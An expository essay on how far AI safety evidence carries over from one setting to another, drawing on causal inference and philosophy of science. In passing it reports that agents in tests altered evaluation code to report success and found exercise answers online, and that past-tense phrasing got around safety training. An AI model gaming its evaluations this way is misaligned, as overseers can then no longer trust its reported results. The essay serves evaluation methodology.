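# Assessing AI safety claims carried over from one setting to another

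## What is a transferred safety claim?

A transferred safety claim is a claim that something is safe, or makes other things safe, in one setting because this was true in another. It may be about a product, a technique, a test result or a way of governing a technology. Companies that sell artificial intelligence make such claims to customers, AI labs make them about new models, and policy researchers make them when they recommend the methods of aviation or medicine. The source setting is the place, system, population or industry that the evidence comes from, and the target setting is the one the claim is about. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called the mistaken version the Portability Trap, in which people reuse an algorithm designed for one social context in another without considering how far it depended on the old one.

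Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do well at naming the condition in a written medical scenario. Someone might infer that members of the public will judge their own symptoms better with a chatbot. This claim has four parts: a finding (models name the right condition), a source setting (a model alone with a written scenario), a test (marking the answers) and an assertion about a target setting (a worried person typing at home). Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a study in which Bean and colleagues checked the assertion with 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. People with a chatbot identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used whatever they normally would, and the groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Users left things out, models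 misread them, and users did not always follow good advice. The original scores may have been correct, but they measured a model alone, while the claim was about a person and a model together.

Social scientists break the settings down further. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) follows the psychologist Lee Cronbach in dividing any study into units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) adds mechanisms and time. Source and target can differ on any of these. Time deserves more attention with AI than with most subjects, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *External Validity* also distinguishes between generalising a result to the population that the sample came from and transporting it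 to a different population. Most transferred safety claims involve transporting, which is usually harder.

A claim can also lack one of its parts. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) claiming that its models lacked the ability to scheme against their developers. The safety case described the models and the test environments but, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), did not define a system to be deployed, so readers cannot tell which system it is meant to show is safe.

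### Four things that people carry over

When a new group of people starts using a finished product, they in effect transfer its safety claims to their own setting, even if nobody has announced that the product is safe for them. Companies built ChatGPT and similar products as general assistants, but by one estimate 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) wrote test conversations for that group and graded the replies for qualities such as empathy and understanding. They estimate that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month with US teenagers about self-injury, some 4% of the total, fall short. This figure gives a rough scale at best, because it depends on assumed rates of use and on an automated grader that agreed exactly with expert judgment on 77% of 30 sampled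 items.

Developers also carry safety techniques from one setting to another. For example, a developer trains a model to decline harmful requests in conversation, then connects it to tools that let it send email, spend money or edit files. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the underlying assumption that a model's behaviour carries over from one relevant situation to another. This assumption is hard to support for a broad trait like safety, because a few serious lapses can make a generally well-behaved agent unsafe. Much smaller changes can also defeat a technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got around safety training.

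A lab that has tested one model may want to apply the result to its next model, or to a version that another company has trained further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, advises against this by default. A single study provides evidence about one configuration of model, task and users, and researchers should say what further evidence would support applying its results to other configurations.

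AI governance also borrows methods from other industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical research for independent review of trials and on civil aviation for mandatory incident reporting, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records similar borrowing of liability rules from nuclear power. The evidence for these methods is seldom a score and usually a history of how institutions behaved. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* concedes that the analogies are imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes a plane airworthy. The methods have also sometimes failed in their original industries. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which favours such borrowing, notes that peer reviewers have passed fraudulent work and that a captain did not listen to his co-pilot at Tenerife, where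 two airliners collided on a runway in 1977.

### What "proven" can mean

A vendor who calls a product proven may have any of three things in mind.

The strongest claim is that somebody compared outcomes with and without the measure and found less harm with it. Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, which Mukundan and colleagues also describe. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window did better during practice than students who never had it, but did worse than them once the researchers took it away. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed that loss. The researchers directly measured the harm in question, which was worse performance in mathematics.

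A claim that a model passed a safety test is weaker than a claim that it is safe in use. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. They found that 79% rely mainly on pass/fail proportions and that 68% test single exchanges in isolation, although people mostly do not use chatbots that way when it matters. They note that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scores relate to outcomes.

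Even a perfect score may say little when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces no harmful output at all. Suppose the true rate of harm is either p or half of p. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^520

If p is 1 in 100, this comes to about 0.07, and someone who started at even odds ends up about 93% confident in the lower rate. If p is 1 in 1,000, it comes to 0.77, and the same person ends up only about 56% confident. Kaur works at a vendor's research lab, but anyone can redo the arithmetic. The calculation is also generous, since it assumes that the prompts resemble what real users will send.

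Wide use is weaker evidence still, though it has some value. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley respected long-established teaching practices because they thought methods that work better probably spread further. However, they considered this selection very crude and thought that which practices survived depended a great deal on chance.

Sellers have obvious reasons to present wide use as evidence of reduced harm. They already know their customer numbers, whereas a study of harm needs a comparison group, takes time and may produce unfavourable results. Wide use is evidence of safety only where harm is visible, people can trace it to the product and complaints reach somebody who counts them. Engineers who accept a component as "proven in use" try to establish roughly these conditions. The conditions are easy to overlook because people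 assume that some customers would have noticed any harm. Without them, a widely used product can behave unsafely for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The buyers' judgment does not fill the gap either. Campbell and Stanley imagine a school principal choosing between an old textbook and a revised one. The principal has to weigh money and effort, complaints from parents and teachers, and the harm to pupils from poorer instruction. Without research on instruction, the principal is likely to give too much weight to money and complaints. A textbook can become widely used through a thousand such decisions without anyone knowing whether children learn more from it.

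### Internal, construct and external validity

Suppose the evidence is of the best kind, a randomised experiment. A good deal still stands between its result and a general claim, as Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Three Faces of Validity*, shows with an imaginary study. Experimenters give 400 students in one dormitory either 20 ounces of dark roast coffee or the same amount of decaf at 7 p.m., at random. Motion sensors then register 20% more activity among the coffee drinkers between 2 and 4 a.m. Call the coffee A, the sensor reading B, and everything about that dormitory on that evening C. The experiment establishes that

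p(B | A and C) > p(B | not-A and C)

or in words, that the reading was likelier with the coffee than without it, there and then. What the experimenters would like to announce is that caffeine (α) disrupts sleep (β) among college students (γ):

p(β | α and γ) > p(β | not-α and γ)

All three terms have changed, from A, B and C to α, β and γ. The original comparison has internal validity if the coffee made the difference, rather than some accident of who got which cup. Construct validity permits the step from A to α and from B to β. It requires that the cause was the caffeine rather than the tannins, and that the effect was disturbed sleep rather than restless limbs. External validity permits the step from C to γ, from one dormitory to students elsewhere.

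A safety claim might be based on how one company's filter, in one configuration, scored on one benchmark using a set of English-language test chats. The buyer takes this to mean that filtering prevents harm among the buyer's own customers.

Methodologists disagree about which kind of validity deserves most attention. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "basic minimum", and quantitative social scientists have since put most of their effort into it. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% at least mentioned external validity, but very few discussed it separately. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that internal validity has no special status, because a general claim fails if internal, construct or external validity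 is missing. In their hypothetical example, a laboratory runs a flawless experiment in Riverside County, California, and finds that a postcard threatening penalties raises turnout for jury service by 10%. The laboratory announces that enforcement messages cause turnout, then sends the same postcard in neighbouring Orange County and finds no effect. Randomisation had established that something worked in Riverside, but it could not identify the active ingredient or the surrounding conditions ("support factors") that the ingredient needed.

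Esterling and colleagues seem right about general claims, but a transferred claim still has to be checked in order. The first step is to check that the original finding was sound and was about safety. External validity, which is whether the finding holds elsewhere, matters only if the finding passes that check. If it fails, the target system might still be safe, but the source evidence would give no reason to think so.

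Unsound findings are common enough in tests of AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases from the detailed records of such tests. Some agents found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs. Others altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and for safety this may be the most worrying case. If a lab wants to know whether a model can break into a computer, and the model fails because its tools misfire, the lab will record a harmless model. A customer with working tools inherits no finding at all, because nobody has watched the model make a proper attempt and fail. (Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" for any gap between a score and the ability behind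 it, which takes in part of what others call construct validity.)

The best evidence on construct validity comes from *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which ran 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. The five benchmarks all derive their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. On the same set of answers to one benchmark's prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% unsafe, while the other four rated roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The harshest scorer appears to count almost any answer as unsafe, and the most lenient counts only answers that give specific harmful detail. An exploratory analysis by type of harm found that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.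 So a good privacy score on one of these benchmarks does not yet predict a good privacy score on another, even for the same model in the same month. It is hard to see how a vendor could use such a score to support a privacy claim about a new country or product.

A finding can also be correct in the setting where it was made but fail to hold in another. Mukundan and colleagues point to software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its performance varied between hospitals, and there were signs that the models could exploit information specific to a hospital.

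### The cost of being wrong in either direction

Accepting a transferred safety claim that doesn't hold in the new setting exposes people to harm, often people who had no say in the decision. In a physician-led evaluation by Draelos and colleagues, four public chatbots gave 888 answers to 222 patient questions. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers could have injured a patient or caregiver who acted on them. These percentages don't estimate how often such answers occur in ordinary use. But a clinic that offered one of these chatbots to patients because it did well on exams might well first learn about the unsafe answers from its patients.

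Refusing all outside evidence also harms people, though they are harder to count. Software can detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and in retrospective tests it closely matched ophthalmologists' judgments. The disease leaves visible marks on the retina, which gives some reason to expect the ability to carry over to a new clinic. The clinic should still test the software on its own cameras and patients. But if it ignored the earlier work altogether, it would spend time and money relearning what was already known, while some patients went unscreened.

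Starting from nothing also takes more testing the rarer the harm is. By Kaur's calculation, cutting the odds of the higher harm rate to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts when that rate is 1 in 100, and about 4,600 when it is 1 in 1,000. Few buyers could repeat that for every new use, and a rule requiring them to try would probably favour whatever they had already installed, safe or not.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses the same dilemma for self-driving vehicles. An operator has a long failure-free record in one environment and wants to move to a different but related one. Discarding the record wastes evidence that was hard to gather, but counting it in full assumes that the two environments are alike. When engineers have good but uncertain reasons to think the new environment is no worse than the old one, the method counts the earlier record at a reduced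 weight and adds evidence from the new roads as it comes in.

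## When does success in one place justify a prediction about another?

The weight an earlier result deserves depends on the reasons for expecting the new setting to behave like the old one. Philosophers of science call this kind of inference extrapolation, and they disagree about what justifies it. Most of their examples come from medicine and social policy.

### Simple extrapolation

The least demanding answer is to carry a result over unless there is a good reason not to. Post, de Beer and Guyatt reviewed 15 publications on how to generalise from randomised trials and recommended a version of this rule to the panels that write clinical guidelines. They argue, roughly, that relative effects, such as a drug cutting heart attacks by a quarter, are usually much the same from one group of patients to another. If a trial finds that effect, and nobody has a compelling reason to think that a clinic's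 patients are an exception, then the drug will cut their heart attacks by about a quarter too.

Fuller (2013), in *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence*, disputes the premise that relative effects are stable. Much of the evidence for it comes from comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, and those trials tend to enrol similar patients under similar protocols. A review of 283 trials in leading medical journals found that 81.3% excluded people with common additional illnesses, 54.1% excluded people on commonly prescribed drugs and 38.5% excluded older people. Agreement among such trials shows that the effect recurs in similar circumstances, but it tells us little about the effect on an 80-year-old with three illnesses. Even patients who meet the entry criteria may differ from those in the trial. Some trials drop people who respond badly during a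 run-in period, and participants are usually monitored more closely than ordinary patients.

Fuller also objects to where the burden of proof falls, because making the inference requires only the trial result, while blocking it requires a compelling reason. Post and colleagues would not let a non-randomised study block it, however closely its patients resembled the ones in question, so the presumption in favour of the inference is very hard to overturn.

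Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the rule also, perversely, permits the most extrapolation where people know least, because in a new field they know of few differences between source and target. Someone buying a new kind of AI agent, for example, probably can't name a compelling reason why the vendor's results won't hold, because nobody has used such agents for long enough to find one.

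Simple extrapolation is sometimes reasonable. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the example of parachutes, whose effect is so large that it outweighs any differences in how fragile people's bones are. It is hard to think of an AI safety measure with an effect that large. For ordinary cases, Reiss sees a dilemma in the rule that we may extrapolate unless there is a reason not to. If any difference between the source and target settings counts as a reason, the rule never permits extrapolation, because the two always differ somehow. If only compelling reasons count, the rule permits many bad inferences.

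### Causal roles and support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright asks for positive reasons instead. In her view a fact is evidence for a prediction only relative to an argument that connects the two, and the argument needs more than the fact. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection of papers that includes a chapter written with Jeremy Hardie, sets out the weakest argument that would get from "it works there" to "it will work here":

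1. The measure can play a causal role in producing the outcome there.
2. If it can play that role there, it can play it here.
3. The support factors that it needs are present here, for at least some individuals.

A randomised trial, however well run, supports only a claim about what happens in the trial setting. To conclude that the measure will contribute to the outcome for some individuals here, we also need to know that it can play the same causal role here and that the necessary support factors are present. Showing the first usually takes a good deal of theory, and finding out the second takes local knowledge. Several organisations vet and store trial results, but Cartwright knows of none that stores this other kind of information. The gap matters because an argument is no stronger than its weakest premise. If nine premises are true and the tenth is false, the argument gives its conclusion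 no support, rather than a 90% probability.

A little algebra shows why a trial result depends on support factors. Cartwright writes the outcome y for an individual i as

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here x is the measure, a is a constant and z stands for all the other causes of the outcome. The term b bundles together everything that the measure needs in order to work for that individual. In an ideal trial, one group gets the measure at level X and the other at level X′. Random assignment makes x independent of both b and z, so the other causes average out, and the difference between the groups is

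Exp(b) × (X − X′)

where Exp(b) is the average of b over the people in the trial. Imagine a nutrition course that adds 10 points to a child's health score if the family has enough food and nothing if it doesn't. Where 60% of families have enough food, a trial will report a gain of 6 points. In a district where 10% do, the same course will produce a gain of 1 point, although neither the course nor the way it works has changed. (The transport formula used by statisticians generalises this sort of correction.)

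Averages can also hide harm. Cartwright mentions an antidepressant that helped teenagers on average but seemed to make some of them suicidal. She deliberately concludes only that the measure will help some people here. That may be reason enough to try a nutrition course, but it is not enough to support a claim that a chatbot will not injure patients. Such a claim requires harmful values of b to be absent or very rare, which a good average does not establish even in the source setting.

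*Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) describes a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave poor mothers of badly nourished children food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Nutrition improved. Bangladesh introduced the same programme, but later evaluations indicated little effect. Hardie and Cartwright's explanation is that the mother decided who got the food in Tamil Nadu, whereas in Bangladesh her mother-in-law did. The mother-in-law had not been to the classes and might well give the food to her own sons.

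A poor result like this has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The mothers may have controlled the food but had too little of it. In that case, education could still play its causal role, but a support factor, enough food, was missing, and supplying more would have helped. Alternatively, the mothers may have had no say over the food, in which case educating them had no causal role to play and the programme should have taught someone else.

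Cartwright and Hardie suggest looking for a more general description of what worked. The programme in Tamil Nadu educated mothers, but it also educated whoever controlled the food, and Bangladesh could have copied it successfully only under the second description. In parts of Africa, the person to teach might be an elder sister. This is good advice, but the right description is much easier to see afterwards, and "mother" presumably seemed adequate until the programme disappointed. The diagnosis is less certain than the failure itself, because Cartwright and Hardie discuss what would follow if educating mothers-in-law worked but don't report that anyone tried it. They add that a programme can change the household it depends on. For example, a mother who meets other women at the classes may find a job and leave the feeding to her eldest child.

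Their other case is about scale. Smaller classes had raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California cut its class sizes quickly and on a large scale. It needed many more teachers and had to recruit people with less experience or training. It also needed more classrooms, and took the space from other activities that had been helping children to read. Hardie and Cartwright call the policy a failure, though their short account gives no figures for either state. In the equation, weaker teachers lowered b, while the lost activities lowered z. A trial in a limited number of schools would not reveal either problem, because it doesn't use up a state's supply of teachers. An AI company could make the same mistake with human review. Ten careful reviewers may catch nearly every bad answer in a pilot, but the company may be unable to find a thousand equally careful reviewers.

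To identify the support factors, one has to know how the measure works, which a record of success may not show. Suppose that cameras have reduced theft in one car park. If they deterred thieves, the next car park should make its cameras visible and need not worry much about the police. If they helped the police catch thieves in the act, the cameras should be hidden and officers should be close by. The first car park's theft figures could be the same in either case. Hardie and Cartwright also recommend a "premortem", in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how it happened. They do not claim a theoretical basis for it, but it might have prompted planners in California to check how many teachers were available.

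Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, agrees with people who distrust theory that running more trials in more varied places helps, but points out that counting successes works only for properties that carry over from case to case. One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, whereas the effect of a social programme may depend on a local arrangement that exists nowhere else. The programme's causal role has to hold "widely enough to cover both here and there", as Cartwright puts it. So a vendor with good results from 20 hospitals has the beginnings of an argument, but still has to explain what the 21st has in common with them.

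### The extrapolator's circle

Cartwright's premises require knowledge of the target, and it may be unclear how anyone could get that knowledge. Critics of animal experiments have argued that to know rats are a good guide to how a chemical affects people, researchers would already need to know how it affects people, which would make the rat experiments unnecessary. Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews.

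Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple version of the problem. In the source setting, X causes Y through Z. An investigator who doesn't check whether the target works the same way can only hope that it does. But checking means confirming that X causes Z in the target and that Z causes Y, which already shows that X causes Y there, so the source study contributes nothing.

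Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ, preferably late ones, where the effects of any earlier difference would show up. Khosrowi draws the mechanism as a chain:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose that the source and target are likely to differ only at Z and E, and that C can affect Y only through E. If changing C changes E in the target much as it does in the source, then any differences between the two settings at the stages between C and E evidently don't block the effect, so the researchers don't need to examine those stages.

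Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so simple extrapolation from mice alone would have suggested it was safe for people. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease, and researchers could not run a trial that fed people aflatoxin. They therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product of the first very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat livers, that product bound to DNA and a characteristic mutation followed, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that rats were the better model for humans.

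This seems to escape the circle, at least in part. Nobody had traced the whole process in a living person, so the rats provided evidence that the human studies lacked. Trott notes as a weakness that some of the comparisons were between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats. More generally, the method requires knowing where source and target are likely to differ. With aflatoxin, the contrast between rats and mice pointed to the second phase of metabolism. Without earlier comparisons, choosing which stages to compare is itself a guess about the target. The last step of the chain, from E to Y, also has to be assumed.

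Reiss adds that mechanisms are often too complicated to work out even in the source, and that scientists have sometimes accepted that one thing causes another long before they understood how. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, list the circle as one of four difficulties that people often overlook when they rely on mechanisms.

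The method is also better suited to showing danger than safety. One intact pathway from aflatoxin to cancer is enough to make aflatoxin dangerous. To show that a substance is safe, researchers would have to rule out every pathway to harm, which they cannot do by comparing a few stages of one pathway. A claim that a particular safeguard works is somewhat easier to check because the safeguard has an intended pathway, though people may find ways around it.

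Khosrowi identifies a further limit. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the cancers had already happened, and the question was whether one had caused the other. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't been introduced yet. For example, free insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them properly. In a region that has never had the nets, existing records can't show whether people would sleep under them or use them for fishing. Handing some out would answer the question, but extrapolation was supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

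For such cases, Khosrowi proposes more modest evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. Residents may overestimate their own diligence or say what they think will get them the nets, so researchers need to check the answers against other sources. Evidence like this avoids the circle because it could not predict the effect by itself. It also won't show how large the effect will be, because two places can share a mechanism and still differ in how strongly each part of it acts.

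A company can often test a new safeguard on a copy of its own system before depending on it, an option toxicologists don't have with a human liver. But the test won't show how staff will treat the safeguard after six months. The company has to predict that, much as people distributing bed nets have to predict how the nets will be used.

### Is an analogy any use?

Another tradition treats extrapolation as argument by analogy. Reiss reports a version from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which we infer that a factor causes certain symptoms in humans because it causes the same symptoms in laboratory animals. Guala at first required humans and the animals to be similar in all relevant respects. They never are, so this requirement would rule out every inference from animals to humans. He later required similarity only in the respects that are relevant according to current background knowledge.

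Some would say that an analogy is unnecessary once the relevant likeness has been stated. Suppose a bank argues that requiring a second person's approval will stop an AI agent from making fraudulent payments, because a second signature does the same for cheques. The bank says the relevant likeness is that an independent person with authority to refuse sees the payment before any money moves. It has then stated a general claim, that independent checks before payment prevent fraud. If that claim is true, it applies to the agent directly, and the experience with cheques is at most one piece of evidence for it. If the claim is false, pointing to cheques does not make it true. And if the bank won't name a likeness, there is nothing to assess, since any two things are alike in countless ways.

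People often can't state the relevant likeness in full, though the objection assumes they can. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are known to cause cancer. Polybrominated biphenyls (PBBs) have a very similar structure, but scientists have studied them much less. Chemists have no complete law for predicting from a molecule's structure whether it causes cancer, but they know that similar compounds tend to act through the same mechanisms. So they have some reason to suspect PBBs, and they know which pathways to examine. Reiss accepts this use of analogy if scientists understand well how the known carcinogen works, but still wants them to examine how PBBs act in humans.

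So an analogy can guide an investigation, but the objection holds against anyone who relies on the analogy alone. The comparison with cheques gives the bank good questions to ask, such as whether the approver is independent and has time to read each request. If the agent sends 500 requests an hour, the approver doesn't have time, and the bank can't take reassurance from the record of cheques. Developers who argue by analogy in an AI safety case also need to investigate whether the comparison holds.

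### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks that all of these approaches begin in the wrong place. Researchers study a source because they can experiment on it, and then try to get from there to the target. That makes the prediction depend on two uncertain steps. Let q be the probability that the source finding is right, r the probability that it carries over, and p the probability that the best available direct study of the target would confer on the same claim. The detour through the source is worth making only if

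r × q > p

If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q has to be above about 0.82. If r is smaller than p, no source study can be good enough, because q cannot exceed 1. So when a buyer doubts that a result will transfer, a vendor's offer of a bigger trial in the original setting may not help.

The formula simplifies real investigations. It gives each method a fixed reliability, and it treats the two routes as alternatives when most people would use both. It also leaves out the chance that the claim is true of the target even though it was false of the source. These simplifications don't affect the main point that better evidence about the source does not raise r.

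Reiss proposes that investigators start with a hypothesis about the target. They ask what they should expect to observe if it is true and what else could explain those observations, then try to rule out the alternatives. They use evidence from elsewhere where it helps with one of these tasks. For example, rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical, and because it is so rare, other causes could hardly explain the link. The animal studies had made the hypothesis more specific, and the human data then supported it.

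Starting from the target also prevents a common misuse of source evidence. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species, so we would expect a positive animal test if a chemical caused cancer in people. But a chemical that causes cancer in some animal may not cause it in people, and Reiss holds that the animal result alone does not justify believing that it does.

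A planner in Bangladesh who started with the local problem would have asked why the children were badly nourished and who decided what they ate before asking what had succeeded in Tamil Nadu. The planner might then have learned early about the mother-in-law's role in those decisions. A clinic considering a chatbot could likewise first list the ways its own patients might come to harm, such as leaving out a symptom or misreading a warning, and then check which of these the vendor's study had examined.

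Starting from the target helps less when the measure is new. In several of Reiss's cancer examples, including aflatoxin, people had already been exposed, so data on the target were available. When nobody has yet installed a safeguard, starting from the target still raises good questions, but some of the answers will have to come from elsewhere. Reiss allows that animal evidence could do more to justify claims about people if scientists had stronger principles connecting the two. Such a principle would serve much the same purpose as Cartwright's premise that the causal role is shared. Reiss and Cartwright seem to disagree more about where to begin than about what a prediction needs. Beginning with the target at least makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing support factor before the programme has been paid for.

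## Can the change in performance be calculated in advance?

Sometimes the change can be calculated in advance. Simple arithmetic gave the right figure when the imaginary nutrition course moved to a district where fewer families had enough food, because food was stipulated to be the only difference. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when such corrections are justified in general, a subject they call transportability. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to external validity and seldom stated the assumptions under which a result does carry over. In their words, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption attracts criticism.

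### Marking where the settings differ

An analyst using their method starts with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The analyst then adds a square, labelled S, with an arrow into each variable that might be produced differently in the target setting. An analyst who leaves the square off a variable is assuming that it is produced the same way in both settings. If every variable has a square, the two settings have nothing known in common, so nothing carries over.

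The analyst then checks whether the effect in the target setting can be calculated from experiments in the source setting and ordinary observations in both. The aim is to avoid needing an experiment in the target.

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If age is the only variable with a square, the result for New York is

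P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

In this formula, y is the outcome, x is the treatment and z is an age group. P is a probability in the source, P\* is a probability in the target, and the vertical bar means "given". do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, instead of observing people who chose it themselves. Σ_z means "add up over all the age groups". The formula multiplies the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds the products.

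For more complicated diagrams, the analyst relies on three rewriting rules, known as the do-calculus, instead of intuition. The goal is to rewrite the target effect until no term contains both a "do" and an S. Terms with a "do" can then be estimated from the source experiment, and terms with an S from observing the target. A term with both would need an experiment in the target. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that this test is both sufficient and necessary for causal effects, so if no such rewriting exists, the effect can't be calculated from the same data without additional assumptions. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether one exists for any diagram.

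Some differences are harmless. If the only difference is that New Yorkers are more willing to take the treatment, the Los Angeles effect carries over unchanged, because the trial assigned treatment at random. A square on the outcome is much more serious, because it means that people of the same age might respond differently in the two cities. The analyst may still be able to estimate the effect from New York's own records, if no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and how they fare. But this is another case of the extrapolator's circle, because the Los Angeles trial then contributes nothing to the estimate.

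### A filter moves from a shop to a hospital

Suppose a vendor sells a filter to stop harmful requests before they reach a language model. The vendor has tested it on a retailer's chat assistant, and a hospital wants it for an AI agent that handles patient records. Some harmful requests are blunt, some are disguised (as fiction, for example), and some are spread over several innocent-looking steps. All the numbers in this example are invented.

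| Type of harmful request | Filter misses | Share in retail chat | Share at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Disguised | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| Multi-step | 20% | 1% | 20% |

In the formula, x is now having the filter switched on, y is a harmful request getting through, and z is the type of request. For the retailer, the overall miss rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.55%

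and for the hospital it is

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 6.0%

The same filter now misses nearly four times as large a share of harmful requests. The vendor could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 1.55%, but the hospital could not calculate its own rate from that number, because the calculation requires the three separate miss rates. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that evaluators, where they can, publish scores reweighted to the mix of tasks in a few typical deployments.

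The three rates may themselves be imprecise. If the vendor tested 1,000 harmful requests in the retail proportions, only ten were multi-step, and the filter missed two of those. The 95% confidence interval for two misses in ten runs from about 2.5% to 56%. Even if the other two rates are exact, the hospital's total miss rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 13%. Reweighting tends to depend most on the cases that were rare in the source, which the vendor has also tested least.

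A miss rate also doesn't account for how often people make harmful requests. If one message in 10,000 is harmful at the retailer and one in 1,000 at the hospital, then about 1.6 harmful requests per million messages get through at the retailer and 60 at the hospital. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the two rates in this way for safety benchmarks. In their data, a 90% refusal rate on sexual content and the same rate on violence and extremism implied exposures that differed by an order of magnitude. The calculation gives the frequency of failures but not their severity, and a failure at a hospital is probably worse.

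### What the 6.0% takes for granted

The hospital's figure assumes that each type of request is as hard to catch there as in retail chat. It might not be. A question about lethal doses stands out in a furniture shop but looks like ordinary work in a hospital pharmacy. If the filter misses 15% of disguised requests at the hospital, the total is

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.20 × 20% = 9.0%

In the diagram, this would be a square on the outcome. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a standard formula to split such a change in two. Written for the filter, with M for the source miss rates and M\* for the target ones, it is

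total change = (average of M over the new mix − average of M over the old mix) + average of (M\* − M) over the new mix

which comes to 7.45 = 4.45 + 3.0 percentage points. If the hospital knew its mix of requests, it could have calculated the 4.45 points before buying anything. It could have found the other 3.0 only by trying the filter on disguised requests of its own. A couple of hundred would probably be enough, since the filter would miss about 30 of them instead of the expected 10.

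The hospital also has to know its true mix of requests. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that neither city records age but both record language proficiency, which correlates with age but does not affect treatment or outcome. The two cities differ in proficiency. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles trial result needs adjusting. If New Yorkers are the same age but acquire their language skills earlier, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well. A similar problem could arise with the filter if the hospital's staff label as "disguised" or "multi-step" many requests that the vendor would have called blunt. The two mixes might then be identical, in which case 1.55% would be correct and 6.0% would be a product of the labelling.

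The filter may also change the mix. If the hospital counted its requests before installing the filter, they came from people who had no reason to rephrase anything. Suppose that half of the blunt requests become disguised ones once the filter starts blocking them. The mix is now 25/55/20, and the filter misses 7.0% even at the retail miss rates. When the treatment affects z in this way, the formula requires P\*(z | do(x)), the mix with the filter in place, which the hospital has not yet observed.

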